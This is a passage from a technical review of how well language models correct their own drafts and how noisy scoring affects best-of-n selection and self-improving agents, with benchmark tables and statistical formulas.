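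This progress may not make revision more useful. A model that corrects itself as it reasons has already removed the faults it can detect by the time it finishes a draft. The remaining faults are mostly ones it missed, so a second pass with the same information has mostly hard cases left to find.

### RefineBench: help with finding faults

*RefineBench* offers the clearest comparison between revision with and without help. It contains 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

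The researchers tested 34 models, each of which could write up to five versions of its answer. In the unaided test, they gave the model no information about the criteria. In the guided test, they told it after each version which criteria it had failed. For two models, they also ran a test in which they supplied the whole checklist without saying which criteria the answer had failed.

| Model | First version | Fifth version, unaided | Fifth version, with checklist | Fifth version, with failed criteria |
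|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to only 20.8% without guidance, but to 98.4% with it. When models were given only half of the criteria, they corrected the faults those criteria covered but made little progress on the rest. They could evidently correct faults once they were told what to correct.

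The gap overstates how poorly the models find their own faults, because a checklist can also supply new information. The researchers and several language models wrote most of the criteria from reference answers, so a criterion may include a requirement that the question didn't state. A person answering without the checklist might also miss it. The strict pass mark also hides partial progress, since a revision that fixes three of five faults still fails.

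Models also decided for themselves when to stop, typically around the third or fourth version, although even the best still failed more than two thirds of the problems. Proprietary reasoning models tended to stop earlier than open ones. Models that went on longer tended to have lower scores.

DeepSeek-R1 checks its work less after its first attempt. On that attempt, its reasoning often includes "Wait" or "Alternatively", followed by a different method. After that, the amount of reasoning falls by about 70%. In one probability problem, its review of the second version describes the solution as "complete and correct", with no need for substantive changes. A model that judges its draft this way would also predict no gain from revising it.

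Results differed by subject. Without help, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, but both gained little in mathematics. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern. A model that finds its faults in one subject may therefore not find them in another. All 34 models date from 2025 or earlier, and later models may do better.

### Where unaided revision works

Faults are much easier to see in some tasks than in others. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* compared five models on logic formulas, difficult reasoning questions, expert-level questions and word games. In the logic test, known as SAT, the model has to assign true or false to each variable so that every condition in a list holds. Finding such an assignment can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list.

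On average, revision removed about 66% of the errors in the logic test. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's score rose from 97% to 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5's results differed sharply between tasks. The last two columns are calculated from the study's counts of repairs and harms.

| Test | First answer | After revision | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
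| Hard reasoning, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| Hard reasoning, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Expert questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

On the expert questions, Haiku abandoned about three quarters of its right answers. It corrected 12% of the wrong ones, close to its original success rate of 11%. Guessing twice would produce roughly the same result, so the small overall gain is not evidence that Haiku found any faults.

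The researchers also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate each kind of question in the reasoning test on how easy its answers were to check and how much reasoning it needed. Revision helped more where answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and where questions needed more reasoning (0.54). On questions rated low on both, such as recommending a film, revision usually had no benefit or did harm.

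The word games had no single right answer to check against. In Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse. Other models improved at the same game, so the problem was how Haiku responded to the instruction to revise.

The logic result supports the first view, since a model that can check its answers can revise only the wrong ones. Its implications for forecasting gain are less clear. A visible fault can still be hard to fix, because an assignment that breaks a single condition may need many changes before it satisfies them all. The study also did not compare revision with fresh attempts, which might have solved many of the same problems with the same amount of compute.

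### Repairs that only fix the format

Some of what researchers count as self-correction may have nothing to do with faults in the reasoning. A revision can count as a repair just because it states the final answer in a form the grading software can read, as in the 29-model study described earlier.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this happens. They split each change in accuracy into two parts: the effect of different answers on questions where the software could read both versions, and the effect of answers becoming readable or unreadable. They did this for 29 combinations of model, test and prompt, including these:

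| Model and test | Total change | From different answers | From readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, exam questions | +14.5 points | +0.7 | +13.8 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, exam questions | +10.5 points | 0.0 | +10.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, exam questions | +8.0 points | −2.3 | +10.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B, exam questions | +4.0 points | 0.0 | +4.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, trivia | +3.3 points | +3.0 | +0.3 |

The largest gains came almost entirely from fixing formatting. Trivia was an exception, where reviewing the draft had a small but real benefit. The two smallest Qwen models did change many of their answers, mostly for the worse.

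Format problems can also make revision look more harmful than it is. With an earlier set of prompts that often led to cut-off answers, revision appeared to lower Qwen3.5 2B's score on school mathematics by 21.3 points. More than half of that loss came from revisions that the software couldn't read. With better prompts and more room for answers, the loss was 1.7 points.

Much of the repair needed no review. Chen and colleagues added the words "Therefore, my final answer is" to Qwen3.5 4B's unreadable mathematics drafts and let the model finish the sentence. It gave the right answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the full review.

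An unreadable draft might still have contained a real mistake that the revision corrected. To test this, the researchers left the text of each draft and revision unchanged and forced the model to end each one with a valid answer. In the six combinations where at least 8% of first answers had been unreadable, this removed between 55% and 85% of the gain that different answers couldn't explain. For Qwen3.5 9B on exam questions, the apparent gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Either the remaining gain includes some real corrections, or asking for the answer again helped the model a little.

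Two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, showed apparent gains of 8 to 27.5 points, but no net gain from different answers. This evidence is weaker because the software couldn't read the answers in 22% to 49% of their first drafts. Those drafts may include the ones for long, difficult problems, where a real review would help most.

The same effect may explain an odd result in the reply by Liu and colleagues. Revision raised Qwen 2.5 14B's score on school mathematics from 74.5% to 88.6%, but a model less than a quarter of its size scored 85.2%. Missing or badly formatted answers could explain the larger model's low first score, though Liu and colleagues attribute the larger gains to model size.

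Format repairs can also make a gate seem better at predicting gain than it is. Software can detect a missing answer without a language model, and a gate that revised every draft with no answer might appear to predict gain very well. The gates in the 29-model study had access to this kind of information. A test of whether models can find faults in their reasoning should exclude drafts with missing answers or report them separately.

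### Correcting a transcript without the recording

Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) also studied false corrections, using speech transcription, in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own transcripts, either from the text alone or with the recording as well, and counted how many error-free transcripts gained at least one error.

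| Recordings | Errors introduced, text only | Errors introduced, with recording |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian science speech | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

In one case, the draft correctly read "loss of hair". Gemini changed this to "loss of hearing" when it had only the text, but left it alone when it had the recording. The two phrases were equally plausible and nothing in the text could have shown which was right, so the text-only correction was a guess.

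Gemini also repaired fewer errors in its own drafts when it had the recording. Without the recording, it used its general knowledge to change "forxa" to the drug name "Forxiga", but with the recording it kept the wrong name. On the audiobooks and medical dictation, Kudryavtsev and colleagues could not detect a difference in the overall error rate. A developer who looked only at that rate would miss most of the harm to transcripts that were already correct.

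Gemini received different instructions, as well as different evidence, with and without the recording. The text-only prompt told it to leave anything doubtful unchanged, which makes its many false corrections more striking. But with the recording, Gemini may have transcribed the speech again and ignored the draft. Voxtral, an open model that rarely edited its transcripts, did not show the same pattern, so the result may apply mainly to models that edit too much.

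With transcripts from a separate speech recogniser, however, the recording led Gemini to make more repairs as well as do less harm. Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that the recording gave Gemini new evidence about another system's transcript, but little about a transcript Gemini had made from the same recording. Voxtral's results contradict this explanation too.

### Faults in one's own text and in other people's

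A model might miss a fault because it can't recognise it, or because the fault is in its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to separate these causes by placing the same error in two positions. In one version, the user's message contains a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model replies. In the other, the wrong answer starts the model's reply, and the model continues from there.

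Tsui calls the difference a blind spot and defines it as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% of the time when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

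Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct it. Tsui traces the problem to training data. Typical examples in ordinary training sets contain no words that signal a correction, while examples written by reasoning models often contain dozens. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) looks for a mathematical explanation of why an error in a token should be harder for a model to detect once the model has written it.

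The two versions differ both in who appears to have made the error and in where the model begins writing. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply and can open with an objection, but when the error is in its own reply, it has to interrupt itself. Tsui acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two differences. A system that requests a critique in a new message also lets the model start a new reply, so the blind spot may be much smaller there.

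The experiment by Silver and colleagues also counts against a general bias in models towards their own text. Most models recovered from errors about equally often whether the opening was their own or another model's. QwQ did far better with its own openings, apparently because an unfamiliar style kept it from starting its usual self-checking.

Natural errors are the more important test. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed them to the same models as someone else's work. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Presenting a draft as another person's may help a little, but models still miss most of the faults. Because all of Tsui's examples contain errors, they can't be used to measure how often this framing, or the word "Wait", would lead a model to change a right answer.

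### Measuring detection and gain on the same drafts

These studies measure how well models find faults or how much revision helps, but none checks whether the faults a model finds in a particular draft predict how much that draft will improve. Researchers could add this check to the test of eight drafts per task described earlier. Before any revision, they would record the model's judgment of whether each draft has a fault, where it is and how likely revision is to fix it. People or reliable tests would establish the true faults. The model would then revise every draft several times, with and without being given the fault's true location.

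Suppose 100 drafts are wrong, and the model correctly locates the fault in 40 of them. If revision fixes 20 of those 40 but only three of the other 60, locating the fault is a good predictor of whether revision will fix a wrong draft. If revision fixes about a quarter of each group, locating the fault doesn't help predict this. And if telling the model where the faults are raises the success rate for the 60 to that of the 40, its main weakness is finding faults, so better criticism would help more than better predictions of which drafts will improve.

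The test would need drafts with natural errors and readable answers, and it should include correct drafts to count false alarms. Some revisions should also receive a false error location, to check whether success comes from the extra instruction to change something, as in the placebo test of program repairs.

Even if criticism helped a model choose which drafts to revise, it would have to help enough to justify the extra calls. Criticising all ten drafts before revising two would take 22 calls to the model, instead of the 14 in the earlier example. The eight extra calls could produce eight more drafts instead.

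## Whether picking the top scorer discards better candidates

Best-of-n returns the draft with the highest score, and some self-improving agents choose which version of themselves to modify next in the same way. For single answers, this fails when the selector scores a wrong draft above a right one. Agents can discard a better candidate even when the scores are accurate, because a lower-scoring version may lead to better later versions than the top scorer would.

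### How best-of-n loses a correct draft

Tomihari and Ichikawa point out that a better selector can approach the oracle's accuracy, but only new drafts can raise that limit. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measured how far an unreliable selector falls short of that limit. A model with about one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. The experiment used a perfect checker but reversed a random share of its verdicts.

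| Selector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (average draft) | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |
| Checker that looks only at the format | 21.3% |

Even a few checking errors can greatly reduce the chance of returning a right draft, because wrong drafts usually outnumber right ones. Suppose two of the 32 drafts are right. A checker that errs 10% of the time approves, on average, 1.8 of the right drafts and three of the wrong ones. If the system picks one of the approved drafts at random, it returns a right one about 42% of the time. If the checker errs 30% of the time, it approves nine wrong drafts on average, and the system returns a right one only about 14% of the time.

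A system can also start from the majority answer and let a checker overrule it. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) notes that this can raise or lower accuracy. The gain is at most the share of questions on which the vote is wrong but some draft is right, and the loss is at most the share on which the vote is right but the drafts disagree.

Suppose an answer with three of four votes is right 75% of the time, and the lone dissenting answer is right 20% of the time. Overruling the majority improves accuracy only if the checker is at least 0.75 / 0.20 = 3.75 times as likely to approve a dissenting answer when it is right as when it is wrong. A checker that errs 10% of the time has a ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, which is high enough to justify overruling the vote. One that errs 30% of the time has a ratio of only 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, which is too low. Similarly, in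 the table, the checker with 10% errors beats the majority vote, and the one with 30% errors does worse than the vote.

### Why the winning score is too high

Many selectors give scores instead of verdicts. Suppose a model writes ten drafts, one of which deserves a score of 70 and the rest 60. A noisy judge randomly raises or lowers each score by 10 points.

The best draft scores either 80 or 60. It wins with 80 but almost certainly loses with 60, because at least one of the other nine will nearly always score 70. The system therefore discards its best draft about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if there were only one rival. The winning draft's score is almost always 10 points too high.

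Choosing the top scorer is better than choosing at random. The chosen draft deserves a score of 65 on average, compared with 61 for a random draft and 70 for the oracle's choice. *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute* (2026), a robotics paper, splits such results into candidate opportunity and selection loss. Candidate opportunity is the gap between the oracle's choice and a random one, here 9 points. Selection loss is the gap between the oracle's choice and the system's, here 5 points. Subtracting the loss from the opportunity gives the 4-point benefit of choosing the top scorer over a random draft.

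*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a general formula for scores from a fresh test, assuming that true differences and errors both follow a bell curve. Let σ be the standard deviation of the candidates' scores and r the share of their variance that reflects real differences. Let κ be the average value of the highest of K random draws from a standard bell curve, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. Then:

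winner's true lead over the average candidate = r × σ × κ

amount by which the score overstates that lead = (1 − r) × σ × κ

With σ at 10 points and r at 0.5, the top scorer among four candidates scores 10.3 points above the average, but its actual lead is about 5 points. Among 16 candidates, the top scorer is 17.7 points above the average, and its actual lead is about 9. Adding candidates therefore increases both the top scorer's actual lead and the amount by which its score overstates that lead.

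### Losses on real tasks

In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) counted the correct answers that a strong system discarded. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Models from late 2025 produced up to 29 candidates per test grid, using text, images or code. Three GPT-5.2 judges then read all the candidates' reasoning together, and the system submitted two guesses.

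At least one candidate was correct for 144 of the 167 test grids. The system submitted a correct candidate for 127 of those grids but not for the other 17. It solved one more grid by combining parts of several wrong candidates. A majority vote would have solved 120, so the judges recovered seven of the 24 grids that voting would have missed.

In one recovered case, 12 candidates gave one wrong grid, eight gave another, and only one candidate was right. The judges found that the candidates differed only at the edge of the grid, and used the two guesses to cover both possibilities. In one of the lost cases, the examples showed water flowing downwards, and the test grid added walls that blocked it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges rejected the others as outliers. Land notes that the examples in such puzzles often fit more than one rule, so the judges face the same ambiguity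 as the models that wrote the candidates.

Selection can work better when a system can test its candidates on something close to the final measure. In *OWE-Bench*, the test of agents on long engineering tasks, picking the attempt with the highest development score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random attempt. Agents also had to choose which version from a single run to submit, and on average their choice scored less than 2 points below the best one available.

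A single accuracy figure may not show how a selector fails, so *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) separately measures how many of the available right answers a selector picks and how much harm it does. A cautious selector may do little harm but still miss many right answers.

### Four pools of agents

*Beneath the Surface*, published in November 2026, modified agents with different scores in the same way to test whether the highest-scoring agents make the best parents.

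Wang and colleagues started with two agents, MiniSWE and Codex, both running on GPT-5.4. Four existing self-improvement methods (AHE, HyperAgents, A-Evolve and GEPA) had each produced an improved version of both agents, once for banking tasks and once for coding tasks. This gave four pools of four agents. The experiment then had four steps:

1. Each of the 16 agents attempted 50 training tasks once.
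2. A-Evolve's process for diagnosing failures and changing an agent used these records to modify each agent three separate times, which produced 48 descendants.
3. Every parent and descendant took a test of 27 banking tasks or 20 coding tasks eight times.
4. The researchers subtracted each parent's score from the average score of its three descendants to get its mean gain.

The highest-scoring parent did not have the largest mean gain in any of the four pools.

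Wang and colleagues also calculated how often existing selection rules would have picked the parent with the largest gain. HyperAgents draws parents at random but favours high scores and few children. A-Evolve takes the highest scorer. GEPA favours agents that do best on particular tasks, even if their overall score is lower. The rules used results from training or validation tasks, not from the final test. (AHE takes the newest version, so its rule didn't apply to these pools.)

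The table gives the average for the three rules. A random choice would be right 25% of the time. The third column is calculated from the study's breakdown of scores by task group.

| Pool | Largest mean gain | Gap between best and worst parent | Rules picked the parent with the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | −2.0 points | about 5 points | 17.5% |
| Banking, Codex | +19.6 points | about 7 points | 8.8% |
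| Coding, MiniSWE | +4.0 points | about 5 points | 59.5% |
| Coding, Codex | +1.5 points | about 10 points | 55.7% |

The Codex banking pool gives the best evidence that picking the top scorer can discard a better parent. The best and worst parents in the pool were only about 7 points apart, so when one lower-scoring parent gained 19.6 points, its descendants scored well above the best agent in the pool. The existing selection rules would usually not have picked that parent.

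In the MiniSWE banking pool, by contrast, even the parent that did best under modification lost 2 points on average, so a system would have done better to keep its top scorer and modify nothing. In the Codex coding pool, the largest gain was too small to change the parents' ranking unless two of them already had nearly equal scores.

### How much four pools can show

If a parent's score were unrelated to its gain, there would still be about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) that none of the four top scorers had the largest gain in its pool. The result is therefore weak evidence that high scorers gain less.

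The study's gain calculation is also biased against the top scorer. The study picks the top parent by its test score, then subtracts that same score from its descendants' scores to calculate gain. Because of regression to the mean, the descendants of a parent that scored high by luck will seem to improve less. Based on the variation between repeated tests, a parent's score was probably off by 2 or 3 points. That error is small compared with a gain of 19.6 points, but it is similar in size to the largest gains in both coding pools.

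The figures for the selection rules largely avoid this problem because the rules used results from other tasks. But each figure comes from only three rules and one winning parent. A rule that always makes the same choice scores either 0% or 100% in a pool, so if one rule chose differently, the average would change by 33 points. That would lift either banking figure above chance or bring either coding figure down to about chance. The contrast between banking and coding may reflect the particular agents in these pools rather than a general difference between the two kinds of task.

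The largest gain also does not guarantee the best descendants. It exceeded the gap between the best and worst parent only in the Codex banking pool.

### Stricter rules for keeping new versions

A system can also reject an agent that would have been a good parent for later versions. Wang and colleagues tested this on 16 sets of agents, one for each combination of method, agent and benchmark. Each set contained the starting agent and three later versions from the same run, including the one the run selected as best.

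One experiment compared each method's original admission rule with a stricter one. The stricter rule admitted a new version only if its average score was higher than the last admitted version's and, on the tasks where it did worse, its score fell by no more than 5 percentage points on average. A separate test then identified the best agent in each resulting set.

The original rules kept the best agent in 15 of the 16 sets, but in 13 of those they kept all four agents and so could not have missed it. The stricter rule kept the best agent in only six sets. In three of the six, the best was the starting agent, which every rule kept. In the other three, it was one of the seven later versions, out of 48, that the stricter rule admitted.

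The stricter rule also relied on only two attempts at each of 19 or 20 tasks, so a version with a small real advantage could easily score below its rival. An archive avoids discarding such versions, but a larger archive makes it harder to choose which version to modify.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* found no benefit from stricter rules for accepting changes in systems that rewrite their own instructions. Under one rule, the system chose a winner using half of the test items and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. Under another, the system used results from earlier runs to judge whether an apparent improvement was likely to be real. With 16 test items, the systems using these rules ended 1.6 and 2.1 points below a system that accepted any version with a higher score, though both differences could be due to chance.

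### The redesigned method

Wang and colleagues used their findings to build EvoAudit, a procedure in which an agent studies the records of earlier runs and proposes changes to the self-improvement method. They added four of the proposed changes to A-Evolve and called the result Audit-Guided Evolution (AGE). The changes affect how the method chooses parents, diagnoses failures, modifies agents and admits new versions.

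AGE still chooses the parent with the highest validation score. If agents tie, it takes the one that does worse than the starting agent on the fewest tasks. It also admits a new version that only matches its parent's score if the new version is cheaper to run. AGE changes diagnosis and modification more than it changes selection. Before editing, the model must link the failure to a likely cause, specify when its correction should apply, and check which other parts of the agent depend on the code it plans to change.

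| Benchmark and agent | Starting agent | A-Evolve | Best of the four earlier methods | AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 27.4% | 26.3% | 32.9% | 34.0% |
| Banking, Codex | 30.3% | 28.1% | 36.9% | 38.1% |
| Coding, MiniSWE | 65.9% | 68.0% | 70.2% | 71.8% |
| Coding, Codex | 69.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 73.5% |

AGE beat A-Evolve by 3.8 to 10.0 points. It led the best earlier method by 0.9 to 1.6 points, which is small given that each method had one run per setting.

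AGE almost always chooses parents by score, so these results don't show that a system should choose them by potential. If anything, they suggest that choosing the top scorer can work well when the modification method is good. The new tie-break may have mattered more than it seems, since ties are likely when agents attempt only 19 or 20 validation tasks once each. Wang and colleagues made all four changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

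### Which parents had the best descendants?

An earlier study, *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looked back at the parents used in a search by POISE, a system that invents algorithms for training language models. POISE started from a standard algorithm, GRPO, and created 63 variants. It used each one to train a small model and scored that model on six sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored 47.8, and the best variant scored 52.5.

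POISE kept three parents in each round. In 11 of 21 rounds, the parent with the strongest later descendant was not the highest scorer of the three. In 26 of 50 pairs of parents from the same round, the lower-scoring parent's best descendant was better than the other parent's.

In one round, the three parents scored 47.3, 45.2 and 44.2. The lowest scorer was designed to make training more stable, which it did, but it also reduced accuracy. One of its descendants changed how strongly the algorithm rewards rare successes, and a later one, which scored 52.5, corrected a side effect of that change. The best descendant of the round's top scorer reached 48.4. In another round, the lowest scorer, at 44.4, led to a variant that scored 50.7, while the top scorer, at 49.2, led to nothing above 48.2.

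Such cases resemble the low-scoring ancestors of the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent. Parents that scored below GRPO were chosen 33 times, and 27 of those choices eventually led to a descendant that scored above it. But the totals do not show that top scorers are worse parents. Choosing the top scorer among each round's three parents would have missed the one with the strongest descendant in 11 of 21 rounds, slightly better than the 14 expected from a random choice. The 26 reversals out of 50 are almost exactly what chance would produce.

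The data also cover only parents that POISE kept. Its selection formula combines current performance with diversity, strength on individual tests and a statistical forecast of how much a variant's descendants will improve. A low scorer could enter the sample only if it did well on some of the other measures. These low scorers were probably more promising than the ones POISE rejected, which would make reversals more common than in a fair sample of all 64 algorithms.

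Luck probably exaggerated some of the successes too. Moving from GRPO to the best variant added 4.7 points, of which about 3.3 came from solving five more of the 30 problems in one competition. A family with many descendants also has more chances of a high score. Xia and colleagues describe their evidence as retrospective, not a controlled test of cause.

### When the top scorer is the right choice

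As with single drafts, a weaker parent's descendants can overtake a stronger parent's only if their extra improvement exceeds the gap between the parents. The analysis by He described earlier found no link in the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs between a parent's quality and its descendant's improvement. That is a reason to choose the highest-scoring parent, unless something other than score can identify a better choice.

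The argument for picking the top scorer is strongest near the end of a search. If a system can create only one more version, it can't spend several rounds improving a promising but weak agent. Earlier in the search, always choosing the top scorer can leave a system revising descendants of one agent after they have stopped improving.

*ShinkaEvolve* (2025) compared three ways of choosing which program to modify. Always choosing the best program worked well at first, but progress soon stalled. Searches that used a rule like the Darwin Gödel Machine's kept improving for longer and ended ahead. Always returning to the original program did worst. Scores were therefore useful, but following them strictly worked less well than sometimes trying a lower scorer. *Meta-Reflective Evolution Effectively Improves Production AI Systems* (2026) describes a system with a similar mixture, which gives a weight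 of 0.65 to elite programs and 0.2 to exploration when choosing parents for its mathematics tasks.

A rule that picks a candidate other than the top scorer must also be right often enough to justify doing so. *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) calculates the break-even error rate for choosing a model for each question instead of always using the best one overall. Suppose the choice matters for 20% of questions, and perfect choices would raise the overall result by 5 percentage points. To do better than the best single model, the selector must choose wrongly on fewer than 5 / 20, or 25%, of the questions where the choice matters.

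### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers could combine the common process of *Beneath the Surface* with a larger and fairer sample of parents:

1. Collect at least 26 pools of four agents, including versions that a search had rejected.
2. Use one set of tasks to identify the top scorer in each pool, and a second set to measure the parents' quality when calculating gain.
3. Modify every parent several times with the same process, then let each family continue for a few generations on the same budget.
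4. Test all the descendants on a third set of tasks. Use some of the repeated tests to pick the best descendant in each family and the rest to score it.
5. Compare the top scorer's family with those of a random parent and of the parent that a forecast ranked highest.

An experiment with 26 pools would have about an 80% chance of distinguishing a rule that picks the best parent half the time from one that picks at random. A single generation, with three descendants per parent, would require testing 416 agents. If each agent made eight attempts at each of 20 tasks, at about $0.90 per attempt as in *Beneath the Surface*, the tests alone would cost about $60,000. Several generations would cost much more.

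Small versions of such a test may be inconclusive. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compared how well an improved agent and the original directed further self-improvement, using three runs of 50 steps for each. The improved agent approached its final score after about 20 steps, and the original after about 40. The researchers still called the result inconclusive and said a larger test would be too expensive.

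The experiment should also use several underlying models. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes an earlier comparison where a self-improved program for improving code helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. Parents that look promising with one model may also be ordinary with another.

Developers could choose parents by score and focus on making better modifications if the top scorers' families usually ended best. If other families often did, developers would still need a way to recognise those parents in advance, so the comparison with the forecast would matter most.

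## Whether self-improving agents can recognise real gains

In each round of self-improvement, an agent builds on the version it chose in the last round, often on the basis of a single noisy score. Most candidate changes have small effects, so the agent can mistake a lucky score for progress.

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of solving each of 60 test tasks. Luck alone typically moves its score by about 6 points. Each of the next ten rounds produces a version that is just as good, and the system keeps a version whenever its score beats the record. By the end, the record will be around 70%, although nothing has improved. The inflated record then blocks progress, because a version with a 65% chance of solving each task would beat it only about one time in six.

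*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) showed this effect in small Qwen models that rewrote their own prompts. The system tested every new prompt on the same 40 problems and kept it if the score rose. When no large improvement was available, the models accepted an average of 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of those changes produced no gain on 120 other problems. The smallest model ended 4.9 points below its starting score, while the largest had no lasting loss.

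Early luck can also compound in agents that keep notes instead of choosing between versions. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied web-browsing agents that wrote down lessons after each task and read them before later ones. The notes increased the variation between identical runs in 17 of 24 comparisons, though each comparison had only three runs. On one benchmark, the better of two note-taking methods raised the average score by 1.5 points when the tasks were in their usual order, which starts with easier ones. That gain could be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, the same method lowered the score by 4.5 points. Some of the notes recommended tools that the agents did not have.

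### Two sources of variation

*The Resolution Hypothesis*, published in November 2026, appears to be the largest study of the problem so far. It proposes that self-improving agents stall because noisy tests cannot identify the better versions, not because models fail to produce any. The researchers carried out 1,030 runs of seven self-improvement methods, using six models and four benchmarks. The methods changed an agent's prompts, written skills, memory or code, but never the model itself.

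For most combinations of method, model and benchmark, the researchers repeated the whole run eight times and tested each final version eight or 16 times. This let them split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of a reported score = σ² + τ²

Here σ is the typical size of the evaluation noise, and τ is how much the true quality of the final version varies between runs of a method. If σ is 4 points and τ is 1.5, the score from one run tested once typically varies by √(16 + 2.25), or about 4.3 points.

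In the experiments, σ ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points and τ from 0 to 12.3. A developer comparing two particular agents only has to account for σ, so repeated tests are enough. Comparing two methods also means accounting for τ, which requires repeating the whole run.

In 171 published results from nine papers, new methods beat their strongest rivals by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results came with an estimate of variation, and only six were averages over more than one run.

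### How many runs detect 3.4 points?

For a true difference of Δ points between two methods, the number of runs that each method needs is:

N = 2 × (2.80 / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands, a single run's score typically varies by about 4.1 points. For a 3.4-point difference, the formula gives 2 × (2.80 / 3.4)² × 4.1² = 22.8, so each method needs 23 runs.

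| Benchmark | Runs to detect 3.4 points, one test each | Runs to detect 3.4 points, many tests each | Runs to detect 1.2 points, one test each |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 | 33 |
| OfficeQA (questions about government documents) | 10 | 5 | 75 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 | 152 |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 181 |

A quarter of the published margins were 1.2 points or less. With one run per method, the best of four methods would rank first only 33% of the time on Terminal-Bench, compared with 25% by chance, and 51% to 73% of the time on the other three benchmarks.

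The table also shows that most of the variation on Terminal-Bench is evaluation noise, so testing each final version repeatedly greatly reduces the number of runs needed. For GEPA, a prompt-rewriting method, with a DeepSeek model, evaluation noise (σ) was 4.0 and variation between runs (τ) was 1.5. If a rival method varied equally, each method would need 25 runs with one test per run, or six runs with eight tests per run, because averaging eight tests cuts σ² from 16 to 2.

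One run on this benchmark uses about 43 million tokens, and each test has 53 tasks. The first plan therefore takes about 1.1 billion tokens and 1,325 test attempts per method. The second takes about 260 million tokens and 2,544 attempts.

### Better versions that selectors miss

The hypothesis requires that models do propose better versions. To check this, the researchers had a DeepSeek model study attempts at ten Terminal-Bench tasks and then write 100 skills, which are sets of instructions for an agent. They tested each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks.

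The agent succeeded 49.2% of the time with a randomly chosen skill. Choosing the best of the 100 skills for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%. Most of that rise is luck, because choosing the best of 100 identical skills in a simulation still gave 58.4%. That leaves about 3.4 points for real differences in quality.

They also point to one skill that succeeded in 57.5% of its attempts across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence, because with 160 attempts per skill, the best score among 100 identical skills could be expected to be roughly that far above the average by chance. So the pool did contain better versions, but they were only modestly better. Larger proposed improvements would help, as would better tests.

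The researchers tested the selectors on a second pool of 100 skills. They gave each selector one attempt per skill on a task, except the rules taken from GEPA and from SkillOpt-Lite, a method that rewrites skills, which got two. They estimated each skill's true quality from the remaining attempts, which they had withheld from the selectors.

| Selector | Picked the better of two skills | Accepted skills that were worse than the starting agent |
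|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50.0% | 30.5% |
| Result of one attempt | 49.7% | 62.1% |
| SkillOpt-Lite's rule | 48.6% | 59.4% |
| GEPA's rule | 48.6% | 31.6% |
| AI judge, separate marks | 45.4% | 39.9% |
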